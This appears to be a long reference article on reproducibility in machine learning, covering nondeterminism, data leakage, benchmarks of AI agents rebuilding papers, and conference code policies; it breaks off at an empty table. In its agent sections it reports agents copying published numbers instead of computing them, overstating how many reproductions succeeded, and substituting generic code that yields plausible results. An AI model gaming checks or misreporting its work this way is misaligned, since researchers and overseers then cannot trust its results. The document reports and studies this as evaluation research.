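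When the code and the paper disagree, there is no general rule about which to believe. The code, if it is the right version, is the better guide to what produced the number. Hicsonmez and colleagues argue that the paper conveys the idea and the reasons for it, so code that does something else misleads readers even when it gives the right score. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, offers a practical approach. It lists each disagreement with a link to the exact file, and the survey team contacted the researchers concerned before publishing. It also separates real contradictions from missing components and from repositories that belong to a later generation of the work, which readers could easily mistake for errors.

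Reviewers don't reliably catch these differences. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (2026) compared the tables in software-engineering papers with the output of the authors' artefacts and found 20 inconsistencies in 13 papers, 57% of those studied. Four were rounding errors, and the papers' authors confirmed 14 of the other 16. All 13 papers had a conference badge certifying that reviewers had found their artefacts reusable, but reviewers can award this badge without comparing every number in the paper.

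### Identical runs with different results

Even the right program with the right settings may not give the same score twice. Fixing the random seed removes only some of the variation. Computers store most of the numbers in a neural network with about seven significant digits, so the order of additions can change the result. Starting from 100,000,000, adding 1 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A graphics chip splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads and adds their results in the order they arrive, which can vary between runs. Training repeats such sums millions of times, and each small difference affects the next adjustment of the weights.

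Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, trained an image classifier 16 times on the CIFAR-100 data set with the same seeds, libraries and model of graphics chip. Its accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 80.2% overall, and from 38.1% to 90.5% on one category, camels. When they also let the seeds vary, another network's accuracy ranged from 87.8% to 98.6%, not counting networks whose runs had plainly failed.

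Pham and colleagues surveyed 901 researchers and practitioners, and 83.8% did not know, or were not sure, that results vary even when the random seeds are fixed. In a sample of recent papers that trained and tested networks, only about a fifth had repeated identical runs to measure the variation. Pham and colleagues cite a paper that reported a 0.8-point improvement on a type of network whose accuracy had varied by 2.9 points across identical runs.

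However, 2.9 points was the largest difference they found with fixed seeds, and later measurements are smaller. In *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (2022), Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller network on CIFAR-100 on three kinds of chip. With fixed seeds, the standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.17 to 0.28 points, whereas a range of 2.9 points over 16 runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.8. For a network trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the standard deviation was 0.05 points.

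But individual predictions varied far more than overall accuracy. Two ImageNet networks with the same seeds disagreed on 14.7% of the test images, almost as many as two networks with different seeds (14.9%). A rerun can therefore match the published accuracy to a tenth of a point even though one in seven predictions has changed. This matters much more to a reader who wants to know what a system predicts for a particular patient than to one checking a score.

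Fixing the random seeds removes only some of the variation between training runs. Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, found that with fixed seeds the standard deviation of accuracy was still 74% of its value with different seeds. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports that training one small network 1,000 times produced 1,000 different sets of weights.

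Software settings can force a chip to add in a fixed order, but this can slow the computation. Zhuang and colleagues found that it roughly doubled computing time for some common networks and added almost nothing for others. In the worst case, on an older chip, the calculations took more than seven times as long. The settings also work only within one type of chip. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), networks trained on two different types can reach similar accuracy and still make very different predictions.

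Some programs vary far more than any of these networks. While choosing material for their benchmark, Siegel and colleagues ran one released program twice on the same web service. It gave a probability of 0.42 the first time and 0.78 the second, and they left it out of the benchmark. An author who had run it only once could have published either number in good faith.

A rerun also leaves out some of the largest sources of random variation. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, studied five tasks, including image classification, language understanding and predicting how protein fragments bind. They varied one source at a time, usually over 200 training runs. The choice of training and test examples caused the most variance. The random starting weights generally caused less than half as much, and the hyperparameter search caused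 about as much as the starting weights. The combined variation was about as large as the typical published improvement.

Someone who reruns released code normally uses the original data split and hyperparameters, so neither varies. Suppose the invented classifier labels 94% of 1,000 test images correctly. On another 1,000 images of the same kind, its score would typically move by about 0.75 points, which is most of its one-point lead over the standard method. With 10,000 images, it would move by about 0.24 points. Rerunning the code on the same images doesn't measure this variation, even if ten reruns all match perfectly.

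### When the number comes out and the experiment is wrong

Rerunning the code does not reveal the most serious errors. One of the most common is data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the program during training. Suppose that a fifth of the test images in the invented paper were also among the training images, and the network had memorised them. It would label all of those correctly, so a score of 94% would mean it labelled only 92.5% of the other images correctly. Rerunning the released code would still give 94%, with any seed.

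Shehzad and colleagues found a leak of this kind in the files released with KGIN. On Last-FM, a music-listening data set, their rerun gave more than twice the recall reported in the paper. The higher result made them suspicious, so they compared the training and test files and found that the leak affected 17,290 of the 23,566 users. They merged the files, removed the duplicates, split the data again and repeated the experiment. On the corrected data and the other two data sets, several simple methods did better than KGIN.

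The data leak in KGIN could be found only because the release included both the code and the exact data split. Without those files, a reader would have seen an ordinary score in a table. Reimplementing KGIN from the text and training it on the released files would have reproduced the leak, and the matching score would have looked like independent confirmation. It is unclear whether the leak inflated the published score, which was much lower than the score from the rerun. The published experiments may have used different files.

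Leakage is widespread in sciences that use machine learning. López-Moreno and colleagues cite a survey that found it in 648 papers.

A milder form of leakage happens when researchers choose settings by looking at test scores. BIGCF, whose published scores were reproduced almost perfectly, uses a different number of passes through the data for each data set, and the paper doesn't explain the choices. The released program displays the test score after every pass. When Shehzad and colleagues used a standard rule for stopping the training instead, accuracy often fell substantially on two of the three data sets. This doesn't prove that the original researchers used test scores to choose the number of passes, but nothing in the release rules it out. According to a study that Shehzad and colleagues cite, researchers tuned on test data in 37% of the papers it examined.

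An experiment without leaks can still support a false claim. The DCCF and BIGCF papers reported that their programs were better than earlier ones, and anyone who reruns the released code will get the same scores for DCCF and BIGCF. But both papers compared the new program with rivals that had not been properly tuned. Each program represents a user or an item by a list of numbers, and the DCCF paper fixed the length of that list at 32 for the rivals instead of looking for the best length. When Shehzad and colleagues tuned the older methods, every one that personalizes its recommendations beat both DCCF and BIGCF on every data set where the team could run it. One of these methods, ItemKNN, recommends items similar to those the user has already chosen. On a fashion data set, it was ready in under three minutes, while another program, KGIN, took almost 33 hours to train and scored lower.

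None of the five recommender papers came with code for the rival methods or for tuning them. A reader could rerun the new program, but to check whether it was better than the rivals, she had to write or find the missing code herself.

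## Can AI agents rebuild a method from the paper alone?

Raff spent eight years trying to rebuild the methods in 255 papers by hand. AI agents can make that many attempts in days, so researchers can now test far more written descriptions than one person could. In a September 2026 test of 33 machine-learning papers whose authors had released no code, the best agent reproduced the main result of 15%.

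Agents first learned the easier task of rerunning working code. In CORE-Bench, Siegel and colleagues gave agents each paper's code and data, and asked questions that could be answered only by running the code. In 2024 the best agent got 21% of the hardest tasks right. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models have "effectively saturated" the benchmark. But Siegel and colleagues left out papers whose results they could not reproduce, so a high score is weak evidence of how well an agent would do on papers in general.

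### How the tests work

Most later tests borrow something from *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which used 20 papers that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had selected for special presentation in 2024. The agent received a paper and had to write all the code from scratch and run the experiments.

To grade the attempts, the OpenAI team worked with the papers' authors to break each paper into small requirements, 8,316 in all, or about 416 per paper. For the invented paper with the 94% classifier, the requirements might include lowering the learning rate halfway through training, completing a run with the standard method, and finding that the new method does better. A language model judged whether the agent had met each requirement, and the paper's score was a weighted average of those judgments.

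In April 2025 the best agent scored 21.0%. Agents earned credit for each piece of a paper, so this score does not mean that the best agent reproduced a fifth of the papers. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) cites scores of 41% for human experts and 27% for the best agent on a few of the papers.

Later scores are much higher, but they come from PaperBench Code-Dev, a lighter version of the test that grades an agent's code and not the results of running the experiments. In *ReproAgent*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report 73.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, against 45.1 for an earlier system, PaperCoder. Neither score is comparable with the 21.0%. Hu and colleagues warn that an agent can swap the paper's algorithm for a generic training loop or alter a formula and still produce code that runs, passes quick tests and gives plausible results.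 A model grading that code may miss the change. *ReproAgent* cites a finding that even strong models detect only 46.7% of real discrepancies between papers and their code.

Keeping the agent away from the answer is hard because the answer is often on the internet or in the paper itself. PaperBench blacklists the authors' repositories. *RECLAIM* avoids the problem by using papers whose authors never released code. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, the software records a digital fingerprint of every figure in the paper to detect when the agent submits a copy as its own output, though it could miss a slightly altered copy.

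Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) took the strictest measures to keep agents from seeing the published results, in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*. In their early trials, agents that could see those results often copied them. They therefore had one model read the paper and write out the method with all the numbers removed, along with empty versions of the results tables. A different agent received only this description, the empty tables and the original data. Software then scanned every file path and web address the agent had opened, and another check looked for results the agent had typed in instead of computing.

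### One hundred papers from NeurIPS

Salunkhe and colleagues sorted 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers by what their authors had released. For each paper, they chose one target result in advance, from the experiment that needed the least compute while still supporting the main claim. For SharpZO, a method for adapting models that handle both images and text, the target was 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite images.

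The agent received the paper's source files, its supplement, links to everything the authors had released, the target number, and up to 96 hours on a powerful graphics chip. It had to install the software, write whatever was missing and decide how to use the time. The model Claude Sonnet 5 then traced each number in the agent's report to the run that produced it, and recomputed scores from the saved outputs where the logs were unclear. An agent that copied a number from the paper got zero. Three people also graded the runs without seeing the model's grades. The model's grades agreed with theirs with an F1 of 0.82, a measure from 0 to 1 that counts both misses and false alarms.

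Four agents tried each paper once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best overall, but Muse Spark 1.2, a model from Meta, reproduced one more of the papers without code.

| What the authors released | Papers | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 34 | 14 (41%) | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 33 | 9 (27%) | 27% |
| No code, though the data were public | 33 | 4 (12%) | 15% |

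The same agent's drop from 41% to 12% is too large to attribute to chance, which would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time. But the drop from 41% to 27% could easily be chance.

The table does not isolate the effect of code, because each row contains different papers. Authors who release no code may describe their methods less fully, or may work on methods that are harder to program. Measuring the effect of code would require giving agents the same papers with and without it.

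The other 85% of the papers are not necessarily badly written. Of the 132 attempts without code, 62 failed because the agent ran the wrong experiment, or wrote the method and never compared any part of it with the paper's numbers. Across all the papers, failed attempts used only 29% of their computing allowance on average, so most agents gave up or declared themselves finished early. In another 76 of the 400 attempts, the agent ran the right experiment properly and still missed the target. Nobody had reproduced these papers by hand on the same machines, so Salunkhe and colleagues could not tell how many of those misses came from the agent, the random seed, the hardware or the paper.

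Agents also judged their own work poorly. They reported 128 successes, but the grader confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes but had 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19 but had 27.

Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so the strongest public models might do considerably better, though some evidence suggests they still fail often. The company UniPat AI gave ten combinations of model and software 93 reproduction tasks, each from a different paper. The best, GPT-6 Astra, completed 13 of them (13.98%), according to 量子位's *ChatGPT踢到铁板了！能破解千禧数学难题，但论文复现率低至13.98%？* (2026). The examples in that report come from physics simulations, not machine learning, but its warning applies to both: a number matching the paper may come from a wrong model or a simulation that never settled.

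### Forty-eight papers in economics and political science

An agent might fail to reproduce a machine-learning paper because the published result was wrong. Kohler and colleagues made this less likely by choosing 48 social-science papers whose results other researchers had already reproduced with the authors' code and data. The original programs averaged about 5,600 lines and were mostly in the statistical languages Stata and R, while the agents wrote theirs in Python.

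The most common result in these papers is the regression coefficient, which estimates how much one thing changes with another. The first test was whether the agent's coefficient had the same sign as the published one (both positive, say, for a policy that raised wages). The three best combinations of model and software matched the sign 85% to 91% of the time, and the worst 75%. This is an easy test, because an agent that always answered "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. The match rates also exclude coefficients that an agent failed to produce, which ranged from 12% to 33%.

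On a stricter measure, the best combination, GPT-5.4 with the program OpenCode, put more than 80% of its coefficients within 1.96 standard errors of the published value, roughly the margin of uncertainty reported in the original papers. Whole tables were harder to reproduce, and even the best agent matched only about a quarter of them almost exactly.

These rates are far above 15%, probably because the task is easier. A paper can state a regression's formula in one line, the result doesn't depend on a random seed, and the agent already has the data. Training a neural network involves many more choices, and each trial takes much longer.

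Kohler and colleagues then had a model compare each agent's program with the original code and identify where they diverged. The model attributed the largest share of the divergences to papers omitting or misstating something the code did. For the strongest agents, the agent's own mistakes were a fairly small part of the total. People who checked a sample agreed that 49 of 53 divergences were real, but they confirmed the stated cause for only 33 of those 49 and were unsure about ten more. It is therefore plausible, but not firmly established, that the papers were the main cause.

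The individual cases are more convincing. One paper did not explain how its data recorded political party. One agent assumed that the code 100 stood for Democrats, while another correctly assumed 200. Another paper reported an F-statistic, a measure of how well part of a regression works, without naming the version. One agent used the default in its software library, while another worked out which version the paper must have used.

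The second agent in each case got closer to the published result from the same incomplete text. A high success rate can therefore come from good guessing as well as from good descriptions.

### How agents fill the gaps

*What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of that guesswork can be made systematic. Drawing on Harry Collins's work on tacit knowledge, it sorts the details that papers leave out by where an agent could find them. Some are in earlier papers that authors assume everyone knows, and an agent can look for them in the code of the cited works. Others appear only when the program runs, for instance when a training log shows that learning has stalled. The rest are habits of a whole field, such as a standard way of preparing images, which an agent can infer by comparing many programs.

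Their system uses all of these sources in turn. On 40 recent papers, its programs came within about 10% of the original code's performance on average. That is a large improvement on earlier systems but still a wide margin for checking a claim, since the method in the invented paper beats its rival by a single point.

It is also a good answer to Collins, because an agent can get from other people's programs part of what his laser builders learned in conversation. But the agent isn't working from the text alone. Li and colleagues' system needs the released code of neighbouring papers, and Hu and colleagues' ReproAgent also searches related repositories while avoiding the official one. If researchers in those fields had withheld their code to encourage better writing, the agents would have had much less to work with.

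A paper can leave out details that any competent reader would fill in the same way, such as how to load a standard data set. But conventions differ between subfields and change over time, as they did with Adam's settings, so a text that is sufficient for an agent in 2026 may not be sufficient for a reader in 2036.

An agent that has memorized the authors' code is a bigger problem, because it can succeed even when the paper describes the method badly. The four models in *RECLAIM* all came out after the papers, and their training data may have included the released code, which would inflate the results in the first two rows of the table. The risk is lower for papers without released code.

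Two studies have looked directly for signs that agents remembered the papers from training. Kohler and colleagues compared five papers published before their models' training data ended with five published afterwards. The agents did slightly better on the newer papers, but the difference was not significant, and ten papers are too few to settle the matter. Alizadeh and colleagues, whose agents did have the original code and data, removed the identifying information and found that the agents could rarely name the paper. The researchers acknowledge that a model could still have partly learned a paper it couldn't name.

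Memory probably helps explain the most impressive result in this literature. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, agents barred from the authors' code made 12 attempts at four papers and matched all 158 results they set out to match. Three of the four papers date from 2016 and 2017 and introduced widely used methods, including physics-informed neural networks, so a model could have learned from years of tutorials and other people's programs. The fourth is a 2023 paper by one of the two researchers who ran the study.

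The agents in that study also chose which results to reproduce and what would count as a match, and those choices varied between attempts. But the software counted a result only if the agent had linked it to a recorded run and a comparison with the paper. It also instructed the agent to treat every missing detail as a hypothesis to test and write down. The researchers found that without such rules, agents often stopped after reproducing part of a paper or counted copied figures as successes.

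Some developers now train agents to fill gaps in papers' written methods. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) blacked out one results figure at a time in 100 well-known papers to create 310 tasks. The agent had an hour and a seventh of a graphics chip to redo the experiment, usually at a smaller scale, and redraw the figure. Their trained model, Faraday, uses GPT-5.5 to write code. It beat both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks and on 60% of tasks from other sciences that it had not trained on. Falck and colleagues note that replication typically exposes underspecified details. An agent that guesses these details better will expose fewer of them unless it records its guesses.

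### Using several agents to test a description

One agent's failure doesn't show whether the text or the agent was at fault, but several independent attempts can. Failures at the same step by most of the agents suggest a problem with the text, while failures at different steps suggest a problem with the agents.

Suppose five agents try to rebuild the invented paper's ten-step procedure. If the text describes every step well, and each agent has a 5% chance of getting any given step wrong, the chance that three or more agents get the same step wrong is about 1%. If the text instead leaves out a choice with three equally plausible options, each agent has a two-in-three chance of picking a wrong one, and the chance that at least three do so is 79%.

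But counting failures misses gaps that most agents fill correctly. Suppose a paper doesn't mention whether training used a warm-up phase, and agents leave it out 80% of the time because that is the usual practice. The table gives the chances at that step.

| What the text does | At least three of five agents get the step wrong | The five agents don't all do the same thing |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the step | 0.1% | 23% |
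| Omits it, and there was no warm-up | 6% | 67% |
| Omits it, and there was a warm-up | 94% | 67% |
| Omits a choice with three equal options | 79% | 99% |

In the second row the agents mostly succeed, so the text would seem sufficient if we only counted failures. The last column is more sensitive to omissions, because agents disagree about an omitted step whether or not the paper followed convention. With ten agents, the 67% rises to 89%. A single dissenting agent may have made a mistake, as the 23% in the first row indicates, so someone has to check what it did and whether the text rules that out.

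The final score can't show where an attempt went wrong, so the test also needs to compare steps. One way is to compare the agents' programs with each other and find the first point where they do different things, which doesn't require the original code. Another is to check intermediate results, if the paper gives any. In *RECLAIM*, agents that successfully rebuilt a method had checked the rebuilt part against a number in the paper before spending computing time on it. The most direct way is to compare the agents' programs with the original code afterwards, as Kohler and colleagues did.

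Once someone has found a likely gap, they can add the missing sentence and give the revised text to fresh agents. If the agents now succeed, the sentence was needed. An author could do all of this before submitting a paper, when the correct program is on her own computer and no model can have been trained on it.

The calculation assumes that the agents are independent, but five copies of one model are not independent. They learned the same conventions, so they will tend to misread the same sentence, which makes an adequate text look faulty, or to make the same lucky guess, which hides a gap in the text. Using models from different companies helps, though they probably learned from much of the same public code. Single attempts are also unreliable. When Kohler and colleagues repeated the same task with the same agent, estimates of the same coefficient differed by more than 1.96 standard errors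 in 25% to 32% of comparisons between two runs. An author who tried only once with each of two agents could easily mistake this noise for a gap in the text.

### What cheap attempts change

In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data sets, and the website AlphaXiv invited anyone with a coding agent to reproduce papers from that year's ICML. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants published 6,816 records of attempts at 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found that at least one claim was verified in 51% of the papers and that 266 papers (12%) were fully reproduced. In 23%, at least one claim was falsified or contested.

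Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the instructions for the agents, told them to use the authors' repository if there was one and otherwise to attempt an independent reproduction, so these were not tests of the text alone. Many attempts were also small. Hugging Face offered the first 750 participants $20 each in computing credit, and Abid blames missing artefacts and limited-scale tests for many of the inconclusive cases.

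The attempts found real errors, including a flawed theorem about robustness and a formula in the code that differed from the one in the theory. Authors confirmed several of the findings and began making corrections. But some of the supposed falsifications were themselves wrong, and independent teams reached conflicting results for 242 papers.

Agents have made programming cheap, but full checks remain expensive because the experiments cost as much to run as before. SAI, an organisation co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, examined all 168 papers that ICML 2026 had chosen for talks, running code and comparing the results with each claim. It completed 105 reproductions, and only eight confirmed more than 80% of a paper's claims, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026). The median cost was about $8,900 a paper, and 17 papers cost more than $100,000. The attempts in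 *RECLAIM* cost $12.21 each on average, mostly for computing. They cost less because Salunkhe and colleagues had picked the cheapest experiment that supported each claim and excluded anything above 96 chip-hours.

The argument that releasing code saves other people months of reimplementation is weaker for a method that an agent can rebuild in an afternoon. The argument that code records choices the paper omits still holds, because an agent would still need weeks of computing to search the 243 configurations in the reinforcement-learning example.

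At present, an agent's failure to rebuild a method is also almost no evidence against it. Suppose, in the earlier example where 20 of every 100 papers owed their result to a bug, that agents match the results of only 15% of the sound papers instead of 80%, and still 5% of those with a bug. A mismatch then raises the chance of a bug from 20% to only about 22%. A match still lowers it to about 8%, but only if the agent didn't adjust its program until it got the published number. Kohler and colleagues hid the results for that reason. Someone who gets a mismatch needs the original code to learn much from it.

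Released code also lets agents check whether a paper matches its implementation. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had agents compare 100 papers with their repositories. The agents could retrieve code for 87 of the papers and found 609 discrepancies in those, mostly missing code and differences between the described and the programmed method. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of the findings and judged 1.7% incorrect and another 8.3% trivial. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran a model on 4,452 published packages of code and data. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices and developed extensions of the original analysis for 923 articles. These extensions, built from released code, are closer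 than a rerun to the changed experiments that Drummond wanted.

Agents also help Raff and Farris's case. Their mechanism depended on strangers failing to rebuild a method and on authors noticing, and agents can produce those failures quickly and in public. But agents also weaken their reason for withholding code, which was to make readers work from the text. A tester can now make an agent do that by blocking its access to a repository that everyone else can use.

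A model trained after a paper's code comes out may have learned that code, and a blacklist can't remove it from the model. Testing a paper's text with agents is therefore cleanest before the code is published.

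## What do conferences and journals require, and how have authors responded?

Most machine-learning conferences encourage authors to release code, but few require it. Authors release code for about half the papers at the leading conferences, and that share has stopped rising.

### The NeurIPS programme of 2019

In 2019 the organisers of NeurIPS introduced a policy on code, a checklist for authors, and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers. Under the policy, which Pineau and colleagues print in full, the organisers expected code only for accepted papers with experiments on a new or modified algorithm, and they did not enforce this. Authors had until late October, five months after submitting, to supply it. The code did not have to run if it depended on confidential data, unusual hardware or paid software, as long as the authors explained what was missing. Authors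 could also submit a fresh implementation instead of the program that had produced their results. They could therefore comply and still leave readers unable to rerun the experiment.

At NeurIPS 2019, about 40% of the 6,743 submissions came with code, as did 74.4% of the final versions of accepted papers. Reviewers accepted about a fifth of submissions, and if they favoured papers with code, more than 40% of the accepted papers already had it at submission. A fairer comparison is with the final versions from 2018, when NeurIPS only allowed authors to upload code and fewer than half of the papers had it. At ICML 2019, whose organisers "highly encouraged" code, the share rose from 36% at submission to 67% in the final version.

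These figures rest on what authors reported. Where authors said they had submitted code, at least one reviewer confirmed it for only 71.5% of the papers, so reviewers saw code for roughly 29% of all submissions. Fewer than half of the reviewers who had code looked at it, while in 3,881 other reviews the reviewer had no code and wished for it. Submissions with code also received higher scores, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.00000001). Reviewers may have rewarded the code, or well-organised teams may both write better papers and have their code ready earlier.

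The checklist was compulsory, and authors had to say, for example, whether their paper clearly described the algorithm, the range of hyperparameters they had tried, the exact number of runs, and error bars. In 97% of submissions, authors said their description was clear. Raff, working on older papers, could reproduce fewer than two thirds of them. In 36% of submissions, authors said error bars did not apply to their results, which surprised Pineau and colleagues because 87% said they had clearly defined their measures. The answers were useful to 34% of reviewers. Pineau and colleagues compared the answers about code with what reviewers reported, but they say the accuracy of the answers in general is still an open question.

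For the challenge, volunteers from 73 institutions chose 173 papers, about 12% of those accepted. Many were students whose professors had made the challenge their final course project. Reviewers assessed 84 of the reports and picked the best for publication in a journal. Pineau and colleagues did not calculate a success rate, because most reports were too detailed to reduce to a single score.

"Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research", the report on the NeurIPS 2019 reproducibility program, gives no conclusive evidence that the conference's code submission policy, checklist and reproducibility challenge improved papers. Submissions grew by nearly 40% that year, so the organizers concluded that the new demands had not put authors off. They considered a voluntary code policy sufficient for the time being and were not aiming for full compliance.

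### The rules in 2026

The table below covers NeurIPS (2026), ICML, ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations), the computer-vision conferences CVPR and ECCV, and the general AI conference IJCAI. It also includes NeurIPS's stricter rules for its separate evaluations and data sets track, along with the policies of the database conference VLDB, the image-processing methods journal IPOL, the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR), and *Nature*. The entries for VLDB and IPOL come from Hicsonmez and colleagues, the one for JAIR from López-Moreno and colleagues, and the one for *Nature* from Pineau and colleagues, who cite its policy as of 2021.

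| Venue | Does it require code? | Related rule |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026, main track | No, but encourages it | Reviewers can't reject a paper merely for lacking code, unless code is central to the contribution |
| NeurIPS 2026, evaluations and data sets | Yes, if the main contribution is a program, such as a benchmarking toolkit | Other authors must justify leaving code out |
| ICML 2026 | No, but encourages it | Organisers take the availability of code into account when they decide |
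| ICLR 2027 | No | Authors may add a statement on reproducibility |
| CVPR 2025 | No, but expects it with accepted papers | Authors who claim a new data set as a contribution should publish it |
| ECCV 2026 | No, but highly encourages it | Authors whose main contribution is a data set or benchmark must publish it |
| IJCAI 2026 | No, but encourages it | The description must let others reimplement the algorithm |
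| VLDB | Yes | |
| IPOL | Yes, ties each paper closely to its code | |
| JAIR | No, but strongly encourages it | Editors reject a paper without review if its checklist is incomplete |
| *Nature* | Expects authors to give readers access | Editors may accept alternatives, as they did for AlphaFold 3 |

NeurIPS is stricter about the text than about the code. It tells authors in its template for 2026 papers that they may answer "no" to the question about open code and data. It also asks whether the paper discloses everything a reader needs to reproduce the main results, and warns that reviewers will view a "no" there unfavorably. Every paper must offer "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility", which may be a full description of an algorithm, trained weights, or access to a model on the company's own servers. Access to a hosted model lets an outsider test its answers but not find out whether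 the training method produced them. NeurIPS defines a superbly written paper in its reviewer guidelines as one that "provides enough information for an expert reader to reproduce its results", which is close to what this reference calls a sufficient description.

IJCAI comes closest to accepting a written method as sufficient. Its organisers accept that code and data may be proprietary, but they expect authors to describe the algorithm well enough for others to reimplement it. 3DV, a conference on three-dimensional vision, counts detailed pseudocode as a code submission in its *Author FAQs*. Raff's results support this only if the pseudocode is detailed, because he had much less success reproducing papers that gave a terse list of steps.

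ICML's rule is harder to interpret, because its organisers say they consider whether code is available but let reviewers decide whether to open the supplementary files, which contain the code. NeurIPS does not require reviewers to read supplementary files either, though they may ask for code during the discussion with authors. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet give a small example of the effect of such rules. At least two of them served as area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of a batch of papers, and handled 74 submissions to recent vision conferences. Sixteen of these had code. Of the 48 reviews those 16 papers received, two mentioned the code, and both only praised the authors for providing it.

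Organisers are stricter when the artefact is itself the contribution. A new benchmark contributes very little if nobody can use it, so ECCV requires papers that claim one as a result to provide a working public link by the final version. Among the large machine-learning conferences, the NeurIPS track for evaluations and data sets has the strictest rules. Authors who present a tool must include runnable code with their submission. Authors of more analytical papers can leave the code out if they justify this in writing, but reviewers may reject the paper if they can't assess its claims without the code.

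Some venues outside machine learning require code. Besides VLDB, Hicsonmez and colleagues name ASIACCS, a computer-security conference that required it in 2026 unless authors gave a valid reason for not supplying it. Nobody evaluated the code that year. Hicsonmez and colleagues did not measure how often papers at these venues can be reproduced, so their work doesn't show whether requiring code achieves more than encouraging it.

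JAIR's editors introduced reproducibility checklists, structured abstracts that present the main parts of a paper in a fixed layout, and badges for papers whose authors release code or data or whose results others have reproduced. They also opened a track for reproducibility reports, in which researchers publish and validate a new public implementation of an earlier JAIR paper. Researchers who spend months checking someone else's paper usually have nowhere to publish the result, and of the four measures only this track addresses that problem.

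No large machine-learning conference has announced a new mandate for 2027 so far. ICLR is keeping the optional statement it "strongly encouraged" for 2026, in which authors point to the parts of the paper and supplement that would help someone reproduce the work. In software engineering, ICSE 2027 asks authors to include a section on whether their data are available, but promises the same review process to those who disclose nothing.

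### The reproducibility challenge becomes a conference track

Joelle Pineau started the reproducibility challenge at ICLR in 2018 as a small experiment, and it has since had eight editions. *MLRC 2026* (2026), NeurIPS's announcement of the latest, says the main difficulty is rewarding the work, because reviewers value novelty and a reproduction study proposes no new method and beats no record. The organisers therefore kept looking for better places to publish. The first reports appeared in ReScience, a journal for reproductions. In 2023 the organisers moved to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a better-known journal with open reviewing, and in 2025 they held their own conference at Princeton. In 2026 the challenge became an official NeurIPS track.

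NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires a study to concern work published in 2025 or later in a leading machine-learning conference or journal. TMLR must accept the study by 30 September 2026, and a committee then checks only that it suits the track. The authors present it at the main conference in Sydney (6–13 December 2026), but it remains a TMLR paper and does not appear in the NeurIPS proceedings. The organisers welcome both successful and failed reproductions, including those done with AI tools. They strongly recommend that authors release their code but do not require it, even for this track.

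The new status gives researchers more reason to reproduce papers, but their studies still can't cover much of the literature. Volunteers took on 12% of the accepted papers in 2019, and every study now has to pass a journal's review first. Participants using coding agents on ICML 2026 papers covered 2,226 in 19 days, but took much less care with each.

### How many papers come with code

Hicsonmez and colleagues examined 55,377 papers from CVPR, ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and ICCV (the International Conference on Computer Vision, held every two years) between 2021 and 2025. A script collected every web address in each paper, and a small language model, InternLM3, picked the one most likely to lead to the paper's code. The script then tried to download the repository, and the model assessed whether its files included training code, inference code and trained weights.

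Hicsonmez and colleagues adjusted the model's instructions until its answers matched a person's on 100 papers. They do not describe testing it on a separate sample and give no error bars, but they believe the remaining errors are small and slightly overstate how much authors release. The percentages below are calculated from their counts, as shares of the papers the script downloaded.

| Conference | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
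|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 39.1% | 47.5% | 45.9% | 46.3% | 44.1% |
| ICCV | 42.2% | | 48.0% | | 41.0% |
| ICLR | 47.7% | 52.2% | 52.3% | 53.0% | 53.0% |
| ICML | 31.3% | 40.1% | 42.6% | 44.1% | 44.4% |
| NeurIPS | 38.4% | 38.2% | 46.3% | 51.0% | 49.3% |

These shares are much lower than the 74.4% that NeurIPS reported for 2019, mainly because Hicsonmez and colleagues checked what the links led to. The model found a link to code in 66% of the 2021 NeurIPS papers. The script could download a repository for 48% of the papers, and only 38% had a repository with any training or inference code. Some repositories contained only a short introductory file. Hicsonmez and colleagues mention repositories still marked "code coming soon" after a year or more.

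The strength of a conference's rule seems to have little effect on how many of its papers come with code. ICLR has the weakest rule of the five conferences but the highest share of papers with code, while ICML, where code counts towards the acceptance decision, has one of the lowest. However, the conferences attract different kinds of papers, and ICML's large share of theory papers may lower its figure.

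Hicsonmez and colleagues report a marked decline in code sharing in 2025 at all five conferences. Their counts support this for CVPR, ICCV and NeurIPS, but the share of papers with code was flat at ICLR and slightly higher at ICML. The decline is clearer for training code, which readers need to check a new training method.

| Conference | Month in 2025 | Training code, previous edition | Training code, 2025 |
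|---|---|---|---|
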